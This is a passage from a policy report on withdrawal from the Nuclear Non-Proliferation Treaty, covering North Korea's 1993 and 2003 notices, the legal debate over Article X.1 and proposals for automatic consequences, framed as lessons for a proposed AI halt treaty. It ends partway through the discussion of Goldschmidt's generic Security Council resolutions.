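# Proposals for Automatic Consequences of Withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Their Use for an AI Halt Treaty

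## How can a state leave the NPT, and what happened when North Korea did?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It took effect on 5 March 1970, and nearly every state has joined it. Any party may leave on three months' notice, and the treaty sets no penalty for leaving. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, which it did in January 2003. The United Nations Security Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had declared a nuclear test.

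Governments and scholars have since proposed automatic consequences for withdrawal, which would begin when a state gives notice or leaves, without a new political decision. Some are procedural, such as a compulsory meeting of the Security Council. Under others, the departing state would lose nuclear material, equipment or money. Drafters of an AI halt treaty, a proposed agreement under which states would stop or cap the training of the most capable AI systems, also have to decide what happens if a state that signs it later wants to leave.

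### The bargain and its enforcement

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and all others. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them (Article I), and every other party promises not to acquire them (Article II). In exchange, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to share equipment, materials and knowledge undertake to do so (Article IV). All parties also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

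Article IV matters for withdrawal because peaceful and military nuclear work overlap. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel separates plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that states have usually read the treaty as allowing parties without nuclear weapons to produce highly enriched uranium and plutonium, as long as they do not make weapons from them.

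Inspection is the safeguard against that last step. Article III requires each non-nuclear party to make an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covering all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Under this comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state declares what it has, keeps accounts of it and reports changes. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements and samples, and also use seals and cameras. If the state's information is not enough for them to do their job, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may include places outside the routine list.

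The IAEA can do little by itself to a state that refuses to cooperate. Its Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments, can decide that the state has broken its safeguards agreement (a non-compliance finding) and can suspend the Agency's technical assistance. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance finding to the Security Council.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can determine that a situation threatens the peace and then order sanctions (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42). Such a resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and fails if any permanent member votes against it, although an abstention does not block it. The five permanent members are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and the General Assembly elects the other ten.

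How far a Security Council resolution binds states depends largely on its verbs. Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, explains that "decides" creates a legal duty, while states ordinarily treat "urges" and "calls upon" as creating none. "Demands" is less settled, since the United States and some others accept only "decides" or an equivalent as binding. A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution because it needs the agreement of all fifteen members and cannot impose sanctions. The remarks that the Council's president makes to reporters after a closed meeting are weaker still, and in April 2003 the Council produced only such remarks.

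### Article X.1, element by element

The exit clause is three sentences long. It gives each party a right to withdraw, "in exercising its national sovereignty", on these terms.

A party may leave the treaty "if it decides" that the conditions for withdrawal hold, and no court, conference or agency has to approve. According to *Controversies*, a teaching unit from the EU's non-proliferation consortium (EUNPDC), the only limit on the state's justification is good faith, which has no clear definition in this context. Lawyers disagree over whether the Security Council or the other parties may second-guess the decision.

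The extraordinary events a state cites for withdrawing must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", so a trade dispute would not qualify. The negotiators did not list the events that would qualify. According to EUNPDC, they wanted withdrawal to remain possible if, for example, a state outside the treaty acquired nuclear weapons or a war broke out.

The events must have "**jeopardized the supreme interests**" of the country. The phrase comes from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground. The withdrawing state itself decides whether events meet this standard, though the wording suggests a high threshold.

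A state must give three months' notice before withdrawing from the NPT. It remains a party, with all its obligations, until that period ends.

**The recipients.** Notice goes to all other parties and to the Security Council.

**The statement of reasons.** The notice must set out the extraordinary events that the state "regards as" having endangered its supreme interests.

American and Soviet negotiators added the last two requirements in 1967; the 1963 treaty had neither. Bunn and Rhinelander interpret the additions as meant to give the Council the withdrawing state's best arguments and time to act on them. But the clause doesn't require the recipients to do anything with the notice, and the Council has no duty to meet. The other parties have no standing body that could meet on their behalf, and the treaty provides for review conferences only every five years.

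### What a state keeps when it leaves

A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state's membership in the treaty. Article 26 of North Korea's agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), keeps it in force only while North Korea "is party to the Treaty". When a withdrawal takes effect, inspectors therefore lose their legal right of access on the same day that the state is released from its duty not to build weapons. The state still has its reactors, nuclear material and trained staff. A state could in principle build an enrichment or reprocessing industry openly, under inspection and with foreign help, and then withdraw and keep it.

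Some inspection rights can outlast membership. A state may have accepted item-specific safeguards, which cover particular facilities or material, before it joined the NPT. Article 23 of North Korea's NPT safeguards agreement suspended earlier agreements of this kind "while this Agreement is in force", which implies that they revive afterwards. This was of little use in North Korea's case. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) lists one such agreement, from 1977, which covered a research reactor and a critical assembly (a small installation for reactor experiments). It did not cover the reactor and reprocessing plant behind the plutonium programme, which came later.

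North Korea only partly fits the pattern of a state that joins the treaty, takes the benefits of membership and then leaves. The Soviet Union had helped it since the 1950s, long before it joined. As Bunn and Rhinelander note, North Korea copied its plutonium-producing reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it largely with uranium from its own mines. Membership did bring some help, since Moscow had made joining a condition of further research assistance. The case shows more clearly how inspection rights can be lost than how foreign technology can be diverted to weapons.

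### The notice of March 1993

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. The treaty allowed it at most eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. Mutalov thinks the delay was arguably a breach, but North Korea faced no consequences for it.

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report, an inventory of its nuclear material, and inspections began. North Korea declared that it had reprocessed spent fuel once, in 1990. By July the inspectors' samples cast doubt on this. The plutonium that North Korea presented matched neither the irradiation history it had declared for the fuel nor the waste that the same operation should have left. The IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", and asked to examine two sites that appeared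 to hold nuclear waste. North Korea answered that they were military sites with no nuclear function.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, invoked the special inspection procedure. On 25 February the Board of Governors declared access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. The Board could have found North Korea in non-compliance then. According to Mutalov, it deliberately avoided the term because such a finding would have obliged it to go to the Security Council, and it wanted to avoid escalation and give North Korea a last chance.

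North Korea gave notice during this interval. Its statement of 12 March cited both the resumption of "Team Spirit", a joint American and South Korean military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the Board's "unjust" resolution. The statement also predicted that refusing the inspection would bring the matter before the Security Council and lead to "collective sanctions". North Korea began withdrawing before anyone had formally found it in breach, which matters for any rule that would penalise only states already in breach when they give notice.

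Blix replied the same day, writing that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until a withdrawal took effect, so the inspection request still stood. North Korea refused to receive inspectors. On 1 April the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. The Agency had then done nearly everything it could, less than three weeks into the three-month notice period. Blix had also written that the treaty's parties would seriously consider North Korea's justification for withdrawing. They could object individually, but the treaty did not provide for a meeting where they could do so together.

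With more than two months left, the Council could have declared the withdrawal a threat to the peace, ordered North Korea to admit inspectors or remain bound by the treaty, and backed the order with sanctions. It had a basis for doing so, because in 1992 the leaders of its member states had declared the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security. Instead, it issued a presidential statement of concern on 8 April and adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May. The resolution "called upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, honour its treaty obligations and comply with the IAEA. A United Nations account records thirteen votes in favour and abstentions from China and Pakistan. Bunn and Rhinelander report that the permanent members other than China, and most of the elected members, had seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty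 and make no nuclear weapons, but China's opposition reduced the text to a non-binding request.

On 11 June 1993, one day before its withdrawal notice was due to take effect, North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal after opening talks with the United States. Article X.1 contains no procedure for suspending a notice. Western governments held that North Korea was still a full party to the treaty. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service, North Korea held that it had already left and had only suspended the effect of its withdrawal for the sake of the talks.

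In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it might have diverted earlier. On 10 June the IAEA Board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. A visit by former US President Jimmy Carter opened the way to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring, and the United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors and supply heavy fuel oil in the meantime. The freeze held for eight years, but it remained unresolved whether North Korea needed only one more day's notice to leave the NPT.

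### The announcement of January 2003

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme, but North Korea later denied making the admission. The consortium that supplied the fuel oil stopped shipments from December. North Korea ended the freeze, began cutting IAEA seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 6 January 2003 the Board called on North Korea to cooperate urgently and warned that it would otherwise find the country non-compliant again.

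Four days later North Korea announced its withdrawal. It wrote to the Council and the treaty parties that the withdrawal "will come into force automatically and immediately" on the following day (Du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*). North Korea argued that only one day of the notice period remained because it had served the rest in 1993 (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Chronology*). Most governments and experts rejected this and counted a new three-month period, ending on 10 April.

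Accounts differ on whether North Korea gave the reasons the treaty requires. Bunn and Rhinelander suggest that it gave none, since it treated the announcement as merely ending the suspension of its earlier withdrawal. But in the letter that du Preez and Potter cite, North Korea gave as reasons President Bush's inclusion of the country in an "axis of evil" and the American policy of pre-emptive strikes. It also disclaimed any intention of making nuclear weapons.

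If the three-month count was right, the safeguards agreement remained in force until April and the IAEA could still act under it. On 12 February the Board declared North Korea in "further non-compliance" and referred it to the Council again. A notice period preserves the right to inspect, but it does not give inspectors access if the departing state has already expelled them. North Korea had ordered the inspectors out two weeks before it announced its withdrawal, so the IAEA could not verify what it was doing.

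The Council took eight weeks to discuss the referral. It had the same options as in 1993, including ordering North Korea to keep complying while the Council examined its reasons for withdrawing. It met behind closed doors on 9 April, the last day before the withdrawal would take effect by the standard count. Afterwards its president, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser of Mexico, told reporters that members had "expressed their concern" and would follow developments, according to UN News' *Security Council holds talks on DPR of Korea nuclear issue*. Mutalov calls this a presidential statement, but the American broadcaster Voice of America reported at the time, in *Security Council Fails to Agree on Statement Condemning N. Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003), that the Council had not agreed on any statement.

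The United States had wanted the Security Council to condemn North Korea. According to RFE/RL (2003), another American-funded broadcaster, China and Russia opposed this because they feared it would escalate the crisis, and they pressed for negotiation instead. North Korea had threatened to treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The invasion of Iraq, then three weeks old, had split the Council, and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, held an elected seat. The United States also did not push hard for a condemnation. Its ambassador, John Negroponte, called the result "an acceptable outcome", according to Lederer's (2003) Associated Press report, *Security Council refuses to condemn North Korea*.

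When 10 April passed, the American, Russian and British governments, which keep the treaty's records, had issued no statement on whether North Korea was still a party. Du Preez and Potter wrote that North Korea had by then restarted its reactor and had reportedly begun moving spent fuel to the reprocessing plant.

### The test of October 2006

Diplomatic talks then took the place of Council action. From August 2003 China hosted the Six-Party Talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea agreed at the talks to abandon its nuclear programmes and return to the NPT, but the agreement was not carried out. In July 2006 North Korea launched a series of ballistic missiles. The Council responded with Resolution 1695, which demanded a halt to missile activity and urged caution in trade with North Korea, but did not invoke Chapter VII. On 6 October the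 Council warned North Korea against a nuclear test, and on 9 October North Korea announced that it had conducted one.

Five days after the test, on 14 October 2006, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, with enforcement limited to the non-military measures of Article 41. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), the resolution banned supplying North Korea with heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods, imposed an asset freeze and travel ban on people tied to the weapons programme, and created a committee of all fifteen Council members to supervise the sanctions. China voted for the resolution but objected to its provision for inspecting cargo.

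The resolution also dealt with the withdrawal, three years and nine months after North Korea announced it. The Council demanded that North Korea retract the announcement and return to the treaty, and it used the binding word "decides" to impose the terms of a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This shows that the Council can put a state back under safeguards obligations after it has left. It does not settle whether North Korea had validly left, because the demand to retract can be read in two ways. The American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* pointed out this ambiguity. North Korea's delegate immediately rejected the resolution, and his government has never complied.

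The record does not show that sanctions in 2003 would have kept North Korea in the treaty. North Korea suspended its first notice of withdrawal when the United States opened talks, and years of increasingly heavy sanctions after 2006 did not bring it back. The case does show that neither the notice nor the withdrawal itself led to any action. The IAEA acted on the breach of safeguards, and the Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear test. The Council's members spent the three months in which North Korea was still bound by the treaty arguing over whether to make a statement.

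Later proposals try to fill this gap. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (2020), Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, accepts that nobody can deny states the right to leave and argues for putting measures in place beforehand to dissuade them from using it. Article X.1 is an obstacle to any such measure because it leaves the decision to the departing state.

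## Does the treaty give an unconditional right to leave?

The legal basis for penalising a withdrawal depends partly on who may judge the departing state's reasons. If the other parties or the Security Council may review them, a state that leaves on a pretext has broken the treaty, and penalties can be based on that breach. If the state is the only judge, its exit is lawful even when its reasons are poor, and a penalty needs some other legal basis. The treaty's wording favours the second view. Even so, a departing state may be liable for breaches it committed as a party, and the Council keeps its powers under the UN Charter.

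### From the test ban to the NPT

The withdrawal clause began in the negotiations over the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. A British and American draft of 1962 listed specific grounds for leaving. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, give three that the negotiators discussed: a breach by another party, a nuclear explosion by a non-party that might endanger the withdrawing state, and an explosion that nobody could attribute. Under the draft, a state that wanted to leave could also call a conference of all parties to assess the situation.

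The American negotiators needed a withdrawal clause because some senators might not accept a treaty that bound the United States while China, which they expected to stay outside, tested nuclear weapons above ground. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) recounts how the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, resisted the list. He held that any state could drop obligations that came to conflict with its supreme interests, and he did not want the text to hint at China. The two sides compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" and dropped both the list and the conference.

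When the two governments negotiated the NPT, the Soviet side thought a detailed exit clause was unnecessary because states could always leave. It also worried that a clause might imply that states had no other way to leave. The Americans again insisted on one, citing the Senate. Italy and West Germany wanted a loose clause because they feared that NATO might dissolve and wished to keep the option of a European nuclear force. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal.

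Brazil and Romania objected to the two additions to the 1963 wording. Brazil argued that the Security Council's job was to keep the peace and that it should have no role in the procedure for leaving a treaty. It also pointed out that some Council members would not be parties, as was later the case with Pakistan in 2003. Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons because it thought the departing government alone should decide what to put in its notice. The American delegate answered in February 1968 that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added in March that the reasons should come from the departing state and would help the Council carry out its functions. As Bunn and Timerbaev quote them, neither delegate said that the Council could approve or refuse a withdrawal.

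### The case that others may judge the reasons

Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, argue that the right to leave is qualified. International law lets a state leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, so a state that doesn't meet those terms cannot rely on them to leave. Article X.1 sets a standard for withdrawal and requires the state to send its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev take this as a clear sign that the recipients may judge whether the reasons are adequate. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, go further and describe the clause as, in effect, a request by the parties that the Council police withdrawals.

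Bunn and Timerbaev think North Korea fails this test. The military exercise it complained of had taken place many times before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also think the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the treaty's subject. This argument is less convincing, because Article III requires the inspections. They disregard the reasons North Korea added in 2003, because it claimed to be completing its 1993 notice and so had to rely on the reasons it gave then.

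Their evidence from the drafting history is weaker than they suggest. They cite Egypt's view that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power" as support for the American and Soviet text. But Egypt said this in March 1966, and the two governments did not table their identical drafts until August 1967. Egypt wanted withdrawal to depend on a breach of the treaty or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another, and the final text has no such limit. Burma wanted to name failure to disarm as a ground for withdrawal. Nigeria asked for a right to leave if a state's refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region, and Brazil for a right to leave over circumstances that might arise in future. None of these proposals changed the clause. The United States and the Soviet Union did not want to define in advance exactly when a state could withdraw.

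### The case that the departing state is the only judge

Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone*, a study of whether Iran could leave the NPT, notes that the withdrawal clause calls leaving a "right", which a state may use "if it decides" that events have endangered "its" supreme interests. The treaty sets up no body to review that decision, and Evans finds no objection to this approach in the negotiating record. He takes the requirement of good faith to mean that the state must sincerely believe its reasons and not use them as a pretext. The other parties can criticize a withdrawal by that standard, but the treaty names nobody to rule on whether the state has met it.

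The United States later adopted this reading. At the 2005 review conference, it called withdrawal a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev consider this inconsistent with the American position during the negotiations. In a 2007 working paper, the United States argued that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the grounds that the reasons for it seem "frivolous or improper".

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, also supports the self-judging view. In December 2001 the United States invoked a similar withdrawal clause, citing the end of the Soviet Union ten years earlier and the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Evans thinks some of these grounds dubious, but he reports that no state, including Russia, challenged its use of the clause. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the comparison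 is weak evidence about the NPT, because the missile treaty's clause, unlike the NPT's, did not mention the Security Council.

The best evidence that the right is conditional comes from April 1993, when the three governments that keep the NPT's records jointly questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. Their statement had no consequences. Security Council Resolution 825 noted it but did not itself dispute the reasons, and the Council did not dispute them in 2003 or in its later resolutions.

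A faulty notice probably does not cancel a withdrawal. Evans follows the international lawyers Masahiko Asada and Frederic Kirgis, who read the three-month notice period as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. On their view, a state that gives one day's notice has broken a duty and may owe reparation, but it has still left. Nielsen and Simpson think the consequences of a faulty notice are uncertain.

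Bunn and Rhinelander also offer a middle position, in which the Security Council may examine and judge a state's reasons for withdrawing, but the treaty gives it no power to veto the exit. The text probably doesn't support any more review than that. They do believe the Council could stop a withdrawal, but only by using its powers under the UN Charter, which it would have even if Article X never mentioned it. The dispute therefore matters most when the Council is deadlocked. Other parties might then want to treat a badly justified exit as void, and no court or conference is responsible for deciding whether they are right.

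### What the law of treaties adds

The general rules on leaving a treaty are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 4, the Convention covers only treaties that states conclude after it takes effect for them, so its rules apply to the 1968 NPT mainly as customary law. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles in the Convention on ending or leaving treaties, which apply where states have not negotiated their own rules. Under Article 54, a party may leave "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty", or at any time if all the parties consent. The NPT has an exit clause, so the question is what that clause requires.

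Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from "any obligation further to perform the treaty" once it takes effect, but does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before then. Under Article 73, the Convention also leaves questions of state responsibility open. A state that hid plutonium while it was a party therefore remains responsible for that after it leaves. Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so negotiators can include duties that continue after a state withdraws.

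The Convention also affects whether North Korea's one-day notice in 2003 was enough. Article 68 lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but neither it nor Article X.1 contains a procedure for suspending one. If North Korea's "suspension" of its notice in June 1993 was really a revocation, it had to give a new three months' notice in 2003.

### Violators, past breaches and lawful exits

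Debates about withdrawal often conflate three claims: that a violator cannot leave, that it can leave but remains liable for what it did as a party, and that others may respond even to a lawful withdrawal. The legal support for these claims differs considerably.

Germany proposed in 2004 that a state could not use the right of withdrawal while it was, or was alleged to be, in non-compliance. Article X.1 contains no such bar. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot cite changed circumstances as grounds for leaving a treaty if its own breach caused them. But Article 60, which covers serious breaches in general, lets the other parties suspend or end the treaty and does not stop the violator from withdrawing. Germany's proposal would also let a rival block a withdrawal just by alleging non-compliance.

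North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal before the IAEA found it in non-compliance, which shows why Germany still included the word. Under the German rule, North Korea would still be a party to the treaty and each of its nuclear tests would violate it, but the parties have never agreed on such a rule.

The view that a state remains liable for past breaches after it withdraws has much firmer support. Germany argued for it in the same 2004 paper, Japan proposed at the 2005 review conference that the parties reaffirm it, and the Security Council affirmed it in Resolution 1887 of 2009. It follows from Articles 70 and 73, and it holds even if everyone accepts that the state has left. North Korea would be liable for breaching safeguards and refusing inspections. It is less certain that North Korea also broke its promise not to manufacture weapons. Evans notes that many lawyers read "manufacture"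 narrowly, so that a state can go a long way towards a bomb before it violates Article II.

Holding a state liable also requires evidence, which is hard to collect once the state has expelled the inspectors. A panel of former leaders and officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed that a notice of withdrawal should prompt immediate verification of the state's compliance, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. But even with good evidence, liability for past breaches does not cover weapons that a state starts to build after it has left.

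The European Union tried to close that gap before the 2005 conference by arguing that everything a state developed for peaceful purposes as a party must stay in peaceful use, and under safeguards, after it leaves. Bunn and Timerbaev agree, because the state acquired its facilities by telling the world it would use them peacefully. The argument is fair but hard to reconcile with Article 70, which ends a departing state's duty to keep performing the treaty. A binding rule would need its own legal basis, such as a supply contract or a Council resolution.

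Others may respond to a withdrawal even if it is lawful. The Security Council can use its Charter powers when there is a threat to the peace, and a valid withdrawal can be one. The Council could therefore have acted against North Korea in April 2003 without deciding whether North Korea had left the treaty. Resolution 1874, which followed a second nuclear test in 2009, again demanded that North Korea retract its announcement and return to the NPT "at an early date". Evans reads this demand as an implicit admission that North Korea had left. He also asks whether the Council may order a state back into a treaty that it left under the treaty's own terms, and finds the order defensible because North Korea had openly admitted to a weapons programme.

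Penalties for lawful withdrawal could fall on a state that is justified in leaving. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, a former US Assistant Secretary of State, imagines a democracy that loses its American security guarantee and faces invasion by Russia or China. He thinks such a state could truthfully claim that its supreme interests were in danger. In support, he cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which he says allows their use when a state's survival is at stake. That overstates the opinion, since the court said it could not reach a definite conclusion on whether such use would be lawful. Ford also thinks it somewhat unfair to change the terms of withdrawal after states have joined. He still wants to deter nearly every withdrawal, and says that no state has yet made a serious case that it faces such a danger.

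### North Korea's seat

The parties had to address North Korea's status almost at once, because a preparatory meeting for the 2005 review conference opened in Geneva on 28 April 2003. The Acronym Institute's *Introduction to the Second NPT PrepCom Meeting* (2003) counted 187 parties, or 188 with North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*, the three record-keeping governments disagreed about how to treat North Korea, as did the other parties.

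The chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, avoided the question. In a statement reproduced by UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, he reported "diverging views", declined to open a debate and took North Korea's nameplate into his own custody. Ford explains that displaying the plate would have signalled that North Korea was still a party, while discarding it would have signalled acceptance of the withdrawal. At later conferences, according to Ford, the plate stayed behind the chair's desk.

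At the 2026 review conference, the parties had still not settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the treaty 191 parties, which includes North Korea. Daum's *North Korea says it is not bound by NPT at UN meeting* reported that North Korea's ambassador, Kim Song, declared during the conference that his country was not bound by the treaty "under any circumstances". Early drafts of the outcome document mentioned North Korea, but the last one did not, and the conference adopted no document. Governments that reject the withdrawal have therefore never had to concede it, but they have also never established what reasons, or how much notice, a valid withdrawal requires.

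## Could a notice of withdrawal oblige the Security Council to act?

Under Article X.1 a departing state must notify the Security Council, but the Council need not respond. From 2004 several governments and officials proposed responses that a notice would trigger. The mildest proposal was for the other parties to consult the departing state. The most ambitious, by Pierre Goldschmidt, was for the Council to declare in advance that a notice of withdrawal is a threat to the peace. None of the proposals could make the Council's members vote for a penalty, but Goldschmidt's would impose some duties on the departing state without a new vote.

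### Consultations and conferences

Germany submitted a detailed proposal at the 2004 preparatory meeting for the 2005 review conference. According to the Arms Control Association's *Major Proposals Strengthen Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2005), Germany wanted any state considering withdrawal to explain its concerns in writing and consult the other parties before giving notice. Germany also suggested a possible list of events that would count as "extraordinary". The treaty's negotiators had declined to write such a list. Germany (2005) resubmitted the proposal on 20 May 2005, a week before the review conference closed.

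These steps would have come before the three-month period, giving diplomacy more time. But a state in a hurry could have skipped them. If a state that gives one day's notice has probably still left the treaty, then a state that gives notice without consulting anyone probably has too.

France, in *Strengthening the nuclear non-proliferation regime* (2004), called the Security Council the "relevant international framework" for decisions after a withdrawal, but set no date by which the Council had to meet. France also proposed that, even without a withdrawal, suppliers would suspend nuclear cooperation with a state if the IAEA could not vouch for its programme, for example because the Agency had found serious breaches or could no longer do its work. The IAEA Board could call for the suspension, and the Council could make it binding on all states. The suspension would not be automatic if the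 state was correcting the problem. North Korea would have met the test for suspension before it announced its withdrawal, because it had already expelled the inspectors.

The fullest timetable is in the European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), which Luxembourg submitted on the EU's behalf. The three-month notice period would begin on the day the withdrawing state sent a written diplomatic note to every party and to the president of the Security Council. No other declaration or public statement could shorten it. The depositaries (the three governments that keep the treaty's records) would immediately start consulting interested parties about the issues the notice raised, taking account of the IAEA's view of the state's compliance. The Council would take up the notice "as a matter of urgency", examine the cause of the withdrawal and consider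 a special IAEA inspection.

The EU wanted the parties to affirm that a withdrawal "could in a given case" threaten international peace, which left the Council to judge each case. It also wanted them to affirm that a state violates the treaty's objectives if it plans its withdrawal in order to start a military nuclear programme. The EU set no deadline for the Council to finish and named no sanction.

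Neither France nor the EU proposed an emergency conference of all the parties, like the one in the 1962 draft of the test ban treaty. Such a conference would have let governments object together. But NPT review conferences adopt their outcome documents by consensus. If an emergency conference did the same, the departing state, still a party during its notice period, could block any conclusion about its own exit.

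### A duty to meet

A review conference cannot require the Security Council to act. The 2005 conference did not adopt the EU's text, and even if it had, the Council would only have received a request. Only the Council itself could create a binding duty to meet.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, wrote in February 2004 that a notice of withdrawal should "at a minimum" lead to an automatic review by the Security Council. In May he suggested a standing "response mechanism" that could include, for example, automatic sanctions. Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Council to announce that it would examine every future withdrawal to find out whether the state was leaving to make nuclear weapons. If so, the Council would decide whether the withdrawal threatened the peace and how to stop the state from building them.

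A duty for the Security Council to meet is the easiest automatic consequence to create. Any Council member can already ask for a meeting, and under Article 27 of the UN Charter the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda. A permanent member that opposes sanctions therefore gives up little by agreeing to a compulsory meeting.

For the same reason, the duty would not achieve much on its own. A compulsory meeting would have prevented the delay in 2003. But in 1993 the Council took up the case well before the exit date, and China's opposition still kept the resolution non-binding.

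A duty to decide would be much harder to create, because the Charter leaves each member free to vote as it likes. The Council can at most make some of its decisions before a case arises, leaving fewer to make during the three-month notice period.

### Compulsory verification

In *A more secure world* (2004), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of sixteen led by Anand Panyarachun, proposed that a notice of withdrawal should prompt immediate verification, on the Security Council's orders if necessary. Bunn and Rhinelander take this to mean that the Council could order a departing state to admit inspectors before its withdrawal took effect.

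Verifying compliance during the three-month notice period makes sense, because safeguards still apply and the evidence is still in place. But three months may be too short. In North Korea's case, almost a year passed between the first inspections and the non-compliance finding. The state can also refuse verification. The Council would then have to vote on an order, which any permanent member could veto, and the panel proposed no penalty for refusing.

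The panel did recommend one consequence that needs no Council vote. It wanted the IAEA Board to resolve in advance that a state that broke the rules would lose all IAEA assistance. No Board member has a veto, so a majority could adopt such a rule. North Korea responded to losing most of its IAEA assistance in 1994 by leaving the agency, which suggests that the rule would not deter a determined state.

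### Goldschmidt's generic resolutions

A permanent member that opposes sanctions can block them at the first stage, when the Council has to determine that there is a threat to the peace. Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed that the Council state in advance that leaving the NPT to make weapons with facilities acquired under the treaty would be such a threat. They wanted the Council to be "prepared to authorize" escalating measures, so it would still have to authorize the measures themselves later.

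In *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime*, Goldschmidt (2007) turned this idea into two generic resolutions under Chapter VII. A generic resolution sets rules for any future case without naming a country.

One resolution would apply once the IAEA reported a state for non-compliance, whether or not the state later tried to withdraw. The state would have to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive fuel-cycle work for a set period, but could keep its nuclear power plants running. If the IAEA asked for more powers, the Council would adopt a further resolution on that state alone. Inspectors would then have prompt access to people and to more locations, and could see and copy original documents and collect environmental samples over wide areas. The state could no longer obstruct them with visa rules or limits on their number. The powers would last until the IAEA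 concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Goldschmidt argues that the IAEA needs these powers because its Board cannot create them. In September 2005 the Board urged Iran to be more open than its agreements required, but Iran had no legal duty to comply.

The other resolution would cover a state that withdrew after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance. The Council would decide in advance that such a withdrawal was a threat to the peace, and the state would have to give up material and equipment it had received under safeguards. None of this depends on showing that the withdrawal is invalid.

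Any permanent member could veto the resolution granting the wider inspection powers, as Goldschmidt acknowledges in an appendix, though he also writes that the Council would "automatically adopt" it. Only the suspension of fuel-cycle work, the finding of a threat and the surrender of supplied goods would follow without a new vote.

Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, broadened the scheme and added deadlines. Any notice of withdrawal, even from a state with a clean record, would now count as a threat to the peace. The Council would have to meet immediately to decide which measures would apply on the day the withdrawal took effect.

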